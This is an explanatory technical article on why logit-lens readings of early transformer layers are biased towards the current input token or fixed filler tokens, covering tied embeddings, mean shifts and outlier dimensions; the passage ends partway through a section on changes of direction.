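# Token bias in logit-lens readings of early transformer layers

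## How the logit lens reads a layer

The logit lens is a method for inspecting the intermediate steps of a transformer language model. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into a prediction of what comes next. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's output and treats the result as that layer's prediction. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and tested it on GPT-2.

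The logit lens requires no training and takes very little compute, so it is a common first tool for looking inside a model. It is less reliable in early layers, where its readings are often biased towards particular tokens for reasons that have little to do with the model's final prediction. These tokens differ from model to model.

### From tokens to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model first converts each token to a vector, a list of numbers, by looking up the token's row in an embedding matrix. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the largest GPT-2 model uses vectors with 1,600 dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical ranges of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and 768 to 8,192 dimensions. Because there are many more tokens than dimensions, the token vectors cannot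 all be at right angles to one another, so a vector that points towards one token also points slightly towards many others.

The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The vector that the model holds at one position after l layers is the hidden state h(l), and h(0) is the embedding (plus, in GPT-2, a vector for the position). A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update F and adds it:

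h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Each layer has its own F, which through attention also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions; the short notation leaves this out.

Engineers call this addition a residual connection, and the running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the original embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers. This matters for early layers because the embedding's contribution stays in the sum until a later layer adds a vector that cancels it.

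### From the last hidden state to a prediction

After the last layer, L, the model turns h(L) into probabilities in three steps. It first normalises the vector. The standard version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction. Either way, the result depends only on the direction of the hidden state, so doubling its length has no effect.

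The model next multiplies the normalised state by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised state. The logit is high when the state points in the same direction as the row, and a longer row magnifies the logit.

Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

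A model uses token vectors for two jobs, reading tokens in and scoring them on the way out. Some models use a single matrix for both instead of two separate ones. This is called tying the embeddings, and Press and Wolf (2016) recommended it in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*. It saves a lot of parameters in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma as tied, and Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and the Pythia family as untied. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, and those with 8 billion or more keep separate matrices.

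In an untied model, a token's input and output vectors point in almost unrelated directions. Lopardo and colleagues measured their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and found 0.012 in an untied OLMo model and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. Rotating one OLMo table to fit the other raised the figure to 0.44, so the two tables share some structure, but the unembedding matrix applies no such rotation. In a tied model, the two vectors are identical by construction. The tied OLMo matrix resembles the untied model's output table more than its input table, with similarities of 0.72 and 0.53 after the best linear fit.

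### Skipping the remaining layers

Because every layer only adds to the stream, the last hidden state is any earlier hidden state plus everything that came after it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, use this to write the model's output as a function of the state at an arbitrary layer l:

logits = W_U · norm( h(l) + sum of all later updates )

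The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

LogitLens(h(l)) = W_U · norm( h(l) )

A softmax then gives a probability for every token. At l = L no updates remain, and the lens returns the model's real output. Researchers usually show the result as a grid, with the positions of the text along one side, the layers along the other, and the top token in each cell. In one of nostalgebraist's grids, GPT-2 is processing the phrase "model with 175" from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top token on the way up is "million", and by the end it is a comma. (The abstract's actual next word is "billion".)

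The formula also shows that the lens leaves out the contribution of later updates. The normalisation and the unembedding are linear apart from a scale factor, so the final logits are, up to that factor, the lens's logits plus this contribution. The lens reading is faithful to the model's output only to the extent that omitting the contribution is harmless, which requires two assumptions.

The logit lens assumes, among other things, that the updates from later layers average to zero. Individual updates still change the state, but if they scattered evenly around zero, the lens would not err in the same direction every time. Belrose and colleagues point out that nothing in training enforces a zero average. The network can come to rely on the average of the later updates as a constant offset, and every early state then lacks an offset that every final state includes.

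The other assumption is that layer l already represents each token along the same direction as the end of the network, given by that token's row of W_U. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that this need not hold, because only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix, and earlier layers may store information along any direction that suits the next computation. How far hidden states drift in practice has to be measured layer by layer. A change of direction makes the lens attribute information to the wrong tokens, unlike a missing constant, which shifts all of a layer's readings the same way.

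*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) makes a more modest use of the lens. It keeps the formula, with later layers' updates set to zero, to measure how close a hidden state already is to one that the output step could turn into the answer. This measurement describes only the current state and leaves open what the later layers will do with it. Readers go wrong when they treat the same grid as a record of what the model "believed" at layer 3.

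The logit lens produces a top token for any vector of the right length, even random noise, because softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities.

### Why the method works at all

Given these assumptions, it is perhaps surprising that the readings ever make sense. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why they do. First, the residual connection passes the hidden state on unchanged when a layer contributes nothing, so the basis (the set of directions that represent given information) stays the same by default unless the model learns to change it. Second, most training runs include weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It favours many small changes over one big one, so hidden states tend to move gradually towards the output.

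Neither reason guarantees that the logit lens will give readable output. nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its hidden states by an arbitrary amount at each layer. A rotation loses no information, and each layer could undo the previous rotation before doing its own computation. The model would make the same predictions as GPT-2, but multiplying its intermediate states by the unembedding matrix would give gibberish.

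The rotation matters because it changes from layer to layer. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that rotating the whole residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm leaves the model's output unchanged, provided every matrix that touches the stream, from the embedding to the output head, is rotated to match. Such a rotation doesn't affect the lens's readings, because the unembedding matrix rotates with the hidden states. The lens fails only when the intermediate states rotate relative to the unembedding matrix.

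Models of that kind are easy to train. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, built 12-layer models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 and inserted one fixed, random rotation partway up the stack. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, the models reached the same quality. A logit lens applied below the rotation would read those layers in the wrong directions, and the error would not be detectable from the models' performance. Even in his unmodified models, what the attention blocks add to the stream is roughly perpendicular to the model's final logits, at angles of 75 to 96 degrees across all twelve layers, measured after the final normalisation and unembedding.

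There is also direct evidence that layers share a basis, but it is weakest for early layers. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model, without retraining it. The model still performed fairly well when they did this to middle layers, which suggests that a middle layer can use a state that a different middle layer produced. Skipping an early layer was catastrophic for performance. The hidden states of the first few and last few layers also differed from those of the middle layers. The logit lens carries a state to the end of the model, so reading an early layer means moving its state from one outlying group to the other, rather than between middle layers, where the evidence for a shared basis is strongest.

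### The one-position offset

A language model learns to predict the next token, so its output at each position has to match the token that follows. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", the hidden state above "is" begins as the embedding of "is" and has to end as a prediction of "Paris". *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a tension built into the architecture. Training pulls the state at position i towards token i+1, while the residual connections keep carrying token i forward.

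Somewhere between the bottom and top layers, then, the hidden state has to stop resembling the current token, i, and start resembling the next one, i+1. nostalgebraist compares this to a deadline, because the more layers a model uses on something that looks like token i, the fewer it has left for producing token i+1. The top token in a cell of a lens grid may therefore be a candidate for the next position or an echo of the current one, which is an input-token readout. If the lens gives "is" above the word "is", the model is almost certainly not about to write "is is". The lens has picked up the input embedding, or something that happens to score like it.

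Despite its name, the unembedding matrix should not be expected to reverse the embedding, so a layer-0 reading need not echo the input token. Elhage and colleagues show why with a transformer that has no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The best such a model can do is predict which token usually follows the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". To do this, its two matrices must together form a table of likely successors. If they were exact inverses, the model would only repeat its input. Real models have layers to do most of the prediction, so their matrices need not form such a table, and one has to check whether a given model's early readings look like echoes or successors.

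### Comparing two predictions

A top token is a thin summary of fifty thousand probabilities. To compare a whole lens reading with the model's actual output, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution p and a second distribution q, it is

D(p‖q) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) · log₂( p(v) / q(v) )

The divergence is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as q assigns too little probability to tokens that are likely under p.

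Suppose a vocabulary has just two tokens, and the final layer gives each a probability of 1/2. If the lens gives them 1/4 and 3/4, the divergence is ½·log₂(2) + ½·log₂(2/3), or about 0.2 bits. If the lens instead gives the first token only 1/1024, the first term becomes ½·log₂(512) = 4.5, the second is about −0.5, and the divergence is about 4 bits. A divergence of several bits is therefore serious, since in this example it means the lens underestimates the probability of one of two equally likely tokens by a factor of 512.

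The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the lopsided distribution as the reference, the same pair gives just under 1 bit, because the token it makes unlikely then has almost no weight in the sum. After commenters raised this issue, nostalgebraist added a warning about it. The original plots showed divergence from the final output, which made the hidden state appear to move sharply away from the input token after the first layer. The jump was still there, but much smaller, when divergence was measured from the input instead.

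At early layers, the top token in a lens reading tends to be the token at the current position, one of a few frequent tokens (such as "the" or a comma) that rank first almost regardless of the text, or a rare token with no visible connection to the text. Which of these appears depends on the model and sometimes on the layer.

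## Why some early layers return the current token

With tied embeddings, the hidden state at layer 0 is close to ideal for predicting the token the model has just read. A logit lens on an early layer can keep returning that token until the layers have added enough to the hidden state to outweigh the token's embedding.

### The condition for an input-token readout

Let x be the current token and y any other token. The hidden state at some layer is

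h = a·e(x) + r

where e(x) is the embedding of x and r is the sum of everything the layers have added so far. The factor a allows for architectures that scale the embedding on its way up. In a standard transformer a is 1 at every layer, and a layer that cancels the embedding does so by adding −e(x), which counts towards r.

In a tied model, each token's logit is the dot product of its embedding with h:

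logit(x) = a·|e(x)|² + r·e(x)

logit(y) = a·e(x)·e(y) + r·e(y)

So x outranks y as long as

a·( |e(x)|² − e(x)·e(y) ) > r·( e(y) − e(x) )

The left side is the advantage x gets from its own embedding. The right side is how far the layers have moved the state towards y and away from x. The lens returns x as its top token only if the inequality holds for every other token y in the vocabulary.

The inequality is an approximation in real models because it leaves out the final normalisation, whose learned scale and offset can change the ranking. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses the same kind of decomposition, writing each final logit as an exact sum with one term per component. It does not count the share that reaches the output directly from the embeddings as explaining the prediction.

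Suppose |e(x)|² is 4 and e(x)·e(y) is 1, so x's logit starts 3 higher than y's. Suppose also that each layer adds 0.5 to y's logit and subtracts 0.2 from x's.

| Layers applied | Logit of x | Logit of y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | x |
| 1 | 3.8 | 1.5 | x |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.0 | x |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.5 | x |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | x |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | y |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4.0 | y |

The ranking flips at layer 5, so a grid of top tokens would show x for five rows and then switch abruptly to y, even though every layer contributes equally to the change.

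The layer at which the top token changes from x to y depends on what the layers do to the embedding e(x). If they leave it in place and only add a push towards y, y does not overtake x until layer 7. If the first layer also subtracts e(x), the logits after that layer are 0 for x and 0.5 for y, so the lens no longer returns x.

The head start also depends on how similar the embeddings are. For two embeddings of equal length L and cosine similarity c, it is a·L²·(1 − c). Guha measured the similarity between pairs of token embeddings in dozens of models and found a group of models with average similarities from about 0.1 to 0.9. Nearly all the models in this group tie their embeddings, though a few tied models fall outside it. In the example above, c is 0.25 if the two vectors are equally long. Raising c to 0.9 cuts the head start from 3 to 0.4. The same r also separates the two logits less,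 because e(y) − e(x) is shorter. With both effects included, the shortest r that can flip the ranking is half the distance between the two embeddings, which falls from 1.2 to 0.45.

Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices doesn't guarantee that the logit lens returns the current token, even before any layer has run, because embeddings can differ in length. If e(y) is twice as long as e(x) and their cosine similarity is 0.6, then e(x)·e(y) is 1.2 times |e(x)|², so y gets a higher logit than the current token x.

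In an untied model, the output vectors u(x) and u(y) replace the embeddings in the scoring, and the head start becomes a·( e(x)·u(x) − e(x)·u(y) ). Lopardo and colleagues measured near-zero cosines between a token's input and output vectors, so the first term is roughly zero. The current token then has no head start over a typical token, and it starts behind any token whose output vector has a clearly positive dot product with e(x), such as a common successor.

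### Models in which the echo lasts

Belrose and colleagues report that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, both of which tie their embeddings, the lens's top token in more than half of the layers is often the input token and not a plausible continuation. Their appendix includes one example grid each for BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M. In the BLOOM grid, the lens gives the input token a very high probability at many layers and positions. Two grids can show that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary text. Belrose and colleagues measure bias using average token probabilities, which can't show this either, because the current tokens and the next tokens over a whole corpus are almost the same collection.

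Lys and colleagues measured how often the lens returns the current token in the tied model Gemma-2-2B. They began with a grid of readings for part of a Wikipedia article on the Fourier transform, which includes the words "musical chord into the intensities of its". In layers 0 to 6, the lens mostly returned these same words, though at "into" and "of" it alternated between the word itself and the marker for the beginning of a text. In the layers that followed, it returned tokens unrelated to the passage at most positions, such as "AnchorStyles", "BoxDecoration" and "lenker". From layer 21 onwards, the readings were plausible continuations, such as "instrument" at "musical".

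The positions switched from the current token to the next one at different layers. The reading at "chord" became "chords" at layer 10, then "itself", and reached the correct next word, "into", by layers 18 to 20. The reading at "musical" stayed "musical" up to layer 20. A single crossover layer for a model therefore averages over tokens that behave quite differently.

Lys and colleagues counted how often the lens's five highest-scoring tokens included the input token, and how often they included the next token, in 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text from the Wikitext dataset. Deep in the network, the matches shifted from the input token to the next token. An ordinary grid shows only the highest-scoring token, so these counts overstate how often it would show the input token.

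To avoid depending on a cut-off, they also measured the cosine similarity between each hidden state and the embeddings of the input token and the next token. They then projected the state onto the line between the two embeddings, where 0 is the input token and 1 is the next. These measurements put Gemma's change at around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 changed similarly at other depths.

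The Mistral result needs a different interpretation because Mistral-7B has separate input and output matrices. The lens scores hidden states with the output matrix, so it can return a different token even when those states stay close to the current token's input embedding. High similarity to the input embedding shows that the embedding is still in the stream, but it implies that the lens will return the current token only if the model uses the same matrix for input and output.

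The unrelated tokens in Gemma's middle layers are less mysterious than they look. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands, some token will have a sizeable dot product with r by chance. If all embeddings had the same length L and random directions, the largest chance product would be about

|r|·L·√(2 ln V / d)

for V tokens and d dimensions. For the largest GPT-2 model, with 50,257 tokens and 1,600 dimensions, the square root comes to about 0.12. An r that has nothing to do with any token would then knock x off the top once it was between eight and nine times as long as the embedding. Real embeddings are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how an echo can end before the layers have settled on a prediction.

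When a lens returns the current token, its output also reveals little about what else the layer contains. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared early hidden states in six models with the endpoints of their own trajectories and those of other texts. At the first measured layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 36% of the endpoints from texts with the same last token were competitive with the state's own endpoint, compared with 6% from texts with a different last token. Token identity clearly shapes early states. Yet after the researchers removed the direction of the input token's embedding, the first-layer states of all six models still resembled their own endpoints more than the alternatives, on average. Some of the remaining resemblance may come from token information stored in other directions, but the comparison among texts with the same last token suggests that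 context also contributes.

### GPT-2 ties its embeddings and barely echoes

*interpreting GPT* reports that GPT-2's early layers "almost never look like the input", even though the model ties its embeddings, which should make it a good candidate for returning the current token. The early layers sometimes give nonsense and sometimes simple guesses about the next token. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual shift from resembling the input in early layers to resembling the output in late ones, which is close to what Lys and colleagues later found in Gemma. In GPT-2, the resemblance to the input seemed to vanish after a single layer.

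The post's later addendum weakens this claim but doesn't reverse it. It measures KL divergence from the input instead of the final output. The input layer's distribution gives almost all its probability to the current token x, so the divergence is roughly −log q(x), where q is the lens's distribution at a later layer. The new plots therefore show how improbable the current token is at each layer. The divergence still jumped after the input, but it stayed below 30, the top of the colour scale, whereas in the original plots it went well above 30.

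The addendum also ranks the input token among all 50,257 tokens at each layer. The rank was often in the hundreds or thousands. A token at rank 500 is in the top 1% of the vocabulary, so the inequality still holds for x against all but a few hundred tokens. In a grid that prints only the top token, x appears to have vanished completely.

A token's rank across the layers depends on its context. One passage in the post contains three commas whose ranks change very differently from layer to layer. All three have the same embedding, so the difference must come from r, which here includes the position vector.

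nostalgebraist also gave the model a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma" and stops just before the second "plasma". The model correctly predicts the word, but the lens shows it only in the very last layers. Above the first "plasma", the input token keeps a strikingly good rank through the network. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. The post itself supplies a difficulty for this idea: the model did not preserve "G" and "PT" nearly as well at their first appearance in another passage, although "GPT" was hardly a predictable word there.

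### How layers remove the current token

The rewriting in GPT-2 begins in the first block. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 Small, defines a token's "effective embedding" to include the output of the first feed-forward block. To justify this, the researchers deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after that block, which in the notation above sets a to 0 for every later layer. The model's average loss on 3,000 documents improved very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

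Later layers in GPT-2 Small thus make almost no use of the original embedding and work from what the first block computes. We can't tell from the experiment whether the first block cancels e(x) or adds something larger. If the block had already cancelled e(x), the deletion would have left −e(x) behind, and the loss would show only that this has little effect on later layers too. In either case, the token's identity can survive in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't score as x, which would explain how GPT-2 copies "plasma" without the word appearing in the grid.

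First layers do unusual work in other models too. Belrose and colleagues removed each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and found that only the first was crucial; removing any other barely affected predictions. Pythia has untied embeddings, so its first layer cannot just be compensating for a matrix shared between embedding and unembedding. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports that the first few and last layers contribute much more to the residual stream than the middle layers. A large early update can remove x's initial lead within a layer or two if it points away from e(x) or towards other tokens. A large update orthogonal to all of these directions would leave the ranking unchanged.

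Lys and colleagues tested whether a model benefits from carrying less of its input upwards. They changed the residual connection to

h(l+1) = α·h(l) + F(h(l))

with α below 1, and trained GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. When they weakened the connection at one layer at a time, doing it at the first layer consistently improved the validation loss. At that point the connection carries little besides the embedding, so the change amounts to lowering a. This fits the deletion result in GPT-2 Small. When they let training choose where to weaken the connection, however, it settled on the last layer, and the resulting models beat the baseline by 0.3 to 0.8 points on four text collections. These are modest gains in small models, and weakening the last connection also shrinks everything that earlier layers have added, not just the embedding.

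Other evidence shows layers directly suppressing the current token. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when it is active. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They looked for neurons that respond to between one and five particular tokens regardless of the earlier text, and found 5,351 in the largest model. The tokens that activate one of these neurons are usually variants of a single word.

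Earlier work had looked at which tokens such a vector promotes, and Voita and colleagues also looked at which tokens it suppresses. One neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model responds to "weather" in its various spellings. Its vector raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather". A single update therefore increases r·e(y) and decreases r·e(x), and both changes weaken the echo. For more than 80% of the token-detecting neurons, the vector pointed away from the tokens that activate them. In these models at least, the echo fades partly because updates lower the current token's score, and not only because they raise the scores of possible next tokens.

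OPT models with at least 13 billion parameters have many of these neurons from the first layer. Smaller models have fewer, and their number rises over several layers before it falls. This is consistent with the long echo in OPT-125M, but the connection is an inference because the study counts neurons, not lens readings.

*Copy Suppression* also examines an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, the second-to-last layer. When the model is about to repeat a token from earlier in the text, this head lowers that token's score. The researchers offer three speculative theories of why such heads form. One is that tied embeddings create a direct path from input to output that favours repeating the current token, and that the heads counteract this effect.

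The heads don't suppress function words such as "of" and "the", whose output vectors are shorter than average in GPT-2 Small. This fits the theory, because a shorter vector means a smaller |e(x)|² and so less of an echo to suppress. But the researchers point out that it also fits their two other theories, and they found weaker heads of the same kind in untied Pythia models. Whatever the heads' origin, they are too close to the output to explain why the echo is missing from GPT-2's early layers.

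### What tying does to the shared matrix

Tying also affects what kind of vector an embedding becomes. Lopardo and colleagues traced the tied OLMo matrix's resemblance to an output table to training. They trained a tied OLMo-1B model from scratch and recorded the gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, reaching the shared matrix from its input and output sides. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the total came from the output side.

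They then trained a version with the input-side gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the matrix's similarity to the untied input table was 0.222, compared with 0.216 without the change, and its similarity to the output table was 0.369, compared with 0.384. Both shifts are in the predicted direction, which supports a causal role for the gradients, but they are very small and each setting had only one training run. The altered model was no better overall on standard benchmarks.

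In two of the three model families, the tied matrix's nearest neighbours match those of the untied output table more closely than those of the untied input table. The tied OLMo matrix shares 73% of its tokens' ten nearest neighbours with the output table and 50% with the input table. For Qwen3, the figures are 71% and 37%. For GPT-Neo and Pythia, they are close, at 41% and 37%.

A tied model therefore feeds its first layer a vector that training has shaped mainly for predicting x as an output. Lopardo and colleagues found that early layers were harder to decode in the tied OLMo-1B than in the untied one, despite the shared matrix. They used the tuned lens, which puts a trained affine map in front of the logit lens, and measured the remaining KL divergence from the final output. At the input layer, it was about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 for the untied one. The gap persisted through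 the early layers and then narrowed.

Besides tying, the two OLMo models differ in which version of the Dolma dataset they were trained on. GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) started at about 17 bits and Pythia-2.8B (untied) at 7. Both were trained on the Pile, but they belong to separate model families. Qwen3-4B (tied) started at about 25 bits and Qwen3-8B (untied) at 12, but these two differ in size. The tied model started higher in all three pairs, so a difference in data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

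However, the 17 and 25 bits are suspiciously high. A lens that gave every token the same probability would be at most log₂(V) bits from the model's output, where V is the vocabulary size. This limit is 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens and about 17.2 bits for Qwen3's roughly 150,000. A trained map that does worse than a uniform guess has probably not finished training.

The echo may explain part of the gap. Belrose and colleagues start each tuned-lens map as the identity, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, so in a tied model the training can begin from a confident prediction of the wrong token. If Lopardo and colleagues started theirs the same way, some of the gap may reflect how long the map takes to learn to undo the echo. The OLMo figures, which are below the uniform limit, are safer evidence. Lopardo and colleagues say they cannot be certain that the higher divergence actually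 harms the model, since later layers may compensate for it.

### Whether tying is necessary or sufficient

Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices does not guarantee that early layers return the current token. GPT-2 is the clearest counterexample, because it uses the same matrix for both but stops returning the current token after one layer. Tying initially favours the current token, and the first few updates to the residual stream determine how long that bias lasts. In Gemma-2-2B, the outcome differs even between neighbouring words.

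Existing evidence suggests that an early echo is much more likely in a model with tied embeddings, but it is unclear whether tying is necessary. The models in which researchers have shown a lasting echo with the lens, BLOOM 560M, OPT-125M and Gemma-2-2B, all tie their embeddings. In an untied model, the embedding itself gives x almost no advantage, so the layers would have to add x's output vector. Nothing in the architecture prevents this. The best linear map from the untied OLMo model's input table to its output table gives an average cosine similarity of 0.574, so an early layer that learned something like that map would produce an echo without tying. The Mistral measurements don't show whether this happens, because they compare hidden states with embeddings and don't report what the lens returns.

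## How layers drift apart and which tokens that favours

An early layer that no longer returns the current token often returns one of a few fixed tokens, almost regardless of the text. This bias comes from representational drift rather than from anything the layer has computed about the text. Belrose and colleagues use that term for changes in how successive layers encode information.

Drift can shift the average hidden state, alter the relative size of its entries, or change the directions that stand for particular tokens. A shift in the average is the simplest to analyse.

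### A shift in the mean

Average the hidden states at layer l over many contexts, do the same at the last layer L, and subtract:

m = average of h(L) − average of h(l)

This m is the average, over contexts, of everything the layers after l add. In any one context they add m + d, where d varies with the context and averages to zero.

Suppose for now that the final normalisation divides every state by the same number s, not by that state's own standard deviation. Everything else before the softmax is linear, apart from LayerNorm's offset b. Let W be the unembedding matrix W_U with the linear parts of the normalisation built into it. Then

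model's logits = W·( h(l) + m + d ) / s + W_U·b

lens's logits = W·h(l) / s + W_U·b

lens − model = −W·m / s − W·d / s

The term with d varies by context and averages to zero, which leaves only the constant term with m. So on average the lens overstates the logit of a token v by −w(v)·m/s, where w(v) is that token's row of W. This error is largest for tokens whose rows point away from m, so the lens favours the tokens that later layers usually push down relative to the rest.

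A toy model has two dimensions, s = 1, no offset and three tokens: "the" with row (1, 0), "cat" with row (0, 1) and "Garland" with row (−1, 0.5). (*interpreting GPT* gives "Garland", a real early reading from GPT-2, as an example of "weird nonsense".) The later layers add (2, 0) to the state in every context. The early state is (−1, 0) in context A and (−1, 1.5) in context B.

| Context | Logits from | "the" | "cat" | "Garland" | Top token |
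|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model | 1 | 0 | −1 | "the" |
| A | Lens | −1 | 0 | 1 | "Garland" |
| B | Model | 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | "cat" |
| B | Lens | −1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | "Garland" |

In both contexts, the lens lowers the logit of "the" by 2 and raises that of "Garland" by 2, which multiplies the odds of "Garland" against "the" by e⁴, or about 55. The early states differ between the contexts, and so does the logit of "cat", but a grid of top tokens would show "Garland" for both. If the later layers added (−2, 0) on average, the lens would favour "the" instead.

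A constant push determines the top token only when it is larger than the differences the context produces. If the early state in context B had been (−1, 3), "cat" would have scored 3 and "Garland" 2.5, and the lens's top token would have matched the model's. So all of a layer's readings can contain the same error while some of the top tokens are correct.

A component that every hidden state shares need not encode anything. Belrose and colleagues describe a direction along which all the states have a large positive value that barely varies. Setting this value to zero would seriously damage the model, but replacing it with its average would have very little effect, so they used averages when they removed directions from hidden states. The logit lens omits the later updates, which is equivalent to setting them to zero. In the example above, adding (2, 0) to each early state would completely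 correct the readings.

The average update also depends on the current token. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much each attention head attends from one vocabulary token to another, averaged over a corpus. Starting from the input embeddings, they used these averages and the model's feed-forward blocks to compute each token's mean hidden state at every layer. The computed means reproduced the measured ones in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B without any fitted parameters. Part of d is therefore predictable from the current token alone. The lens can have a somewhat different constant error at "the" than at "cat", in addition to the error that all positions share.

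### Outlier dimensions

In real models, s varies. The average gap between the lens's logits and the model's is still a fixed vector for each layer, but it no longer equals −W·m/s, because the normalisation scales up some layers' states more than others.

The normalisation cancels only growth that all the entries of a hidden state share, so it doesn't correct for a few entries growing much more than the others. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) named such entries rogue dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite*. Their values lie far from zero on average and vary far more than those of other dimensions. In the last layer of the language model XLNet, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.8.

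The normalisation lets one such entry affect all the others. Suppose a state has 5,120 dimensions, as in Pythia 12B, and its entries have a standard deviation of 1. Changing one entry to 500 raises the standard deviation to about 7. The normalisation then shrinks every ordinary entry sevenfold and reduces the outlier to about 71. An outlier of 5,000 would shrink the ordinary entries seventyfold, but it would also be reduced to about 71, because no normalised entry can exceed the square root of the number of dimensions.

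An outlier's contribution to the logits comes from a single column of the unembedding matrix, which holds one number per token. If the outlier has roughly the same value in every context, it raises the same tokens' logits each time, much as a shift in the mean does. It also shrinks the entries that carry information about the context, so they do less to offset this effect.

The size of the effect varies widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. That model has 1,536 dimensions, so an entry of 8,000 makes the normalisation divide all the others by at least 200. In Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the largest values grow gradually and reach only 30 to 40 in the final layers. An entry of 40 among Llama's 4,096 dimensions would by itself give a root mean square of about 0.6, so ordinary entries of around 1 would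 still determine most of the scale.

Outliers distort early readings only if they differ between the early layer and the last one, as they do in GPT-2. Timkey and van Schijndel measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of 500,000 random pairs of tokens, then measured it again without the three dimensions that contributed most. The new similarities explained 99.6% of the variation in the original ones at the embedding layer, but only 23% at the last layer.

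In other models the largest values appear early and disappear before the output. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traced these "massive activations" in models from the Llama, GPT-2 and Qwen families. They first appeared in the feed-forward block of the first layer, and the residual connections carried them through the middle layers. The final layers then suppressed them by producing values of similar size and opposite sign in the same dimensions. A lens on a middle layer skips this suppression, so it decodes a state containing a very large value that the output step does not normally receive.

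Massive activations occur only at some positions. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) links the outliers in layer outputs to the first token of a text and to tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop. An outlier can therefore determine the reading in a few columns of a lens grid, above the first token or the full stops, while other columns are unaffected.

Large entries do not always move the logits in proportion to their size, because the final normalisation's learned scale can damp a dimension that would otherwise dominate. When Timkey and van Schijndel set single dimensions to zero in the last four layers of four models, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the predictions. A histogram of activations can locate an outlier, but the outlier's effect on the lens also depends on the learned scale and on its column in the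 unembedding matrix.

A small test on GPT-2 suggests that these columns favour filler tokens there. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a 2026 blog post by a self-described beginner, tests the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of average derivatives before decoding it. Keeping only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries seemed to improve the lens, which then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers instead of none. But across 60 prompts it returned only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. The score had improved because common tokens are often a passable guess. The post traces the surviving entries to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

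### Changes of direction

A mean shift and an outlier both leave the ordinary entries meaning what they meant before. A change of direction does not. Suppose the layers after l did nothing except rotate the state, so that h(L) = R·h(l) for some rotation R. If the early states have the average μ and a particular state is μ + δ, then, with s fixed as before,

lens − model = W·(μ − R·μ) / s + W·(δ − R·δ) / s

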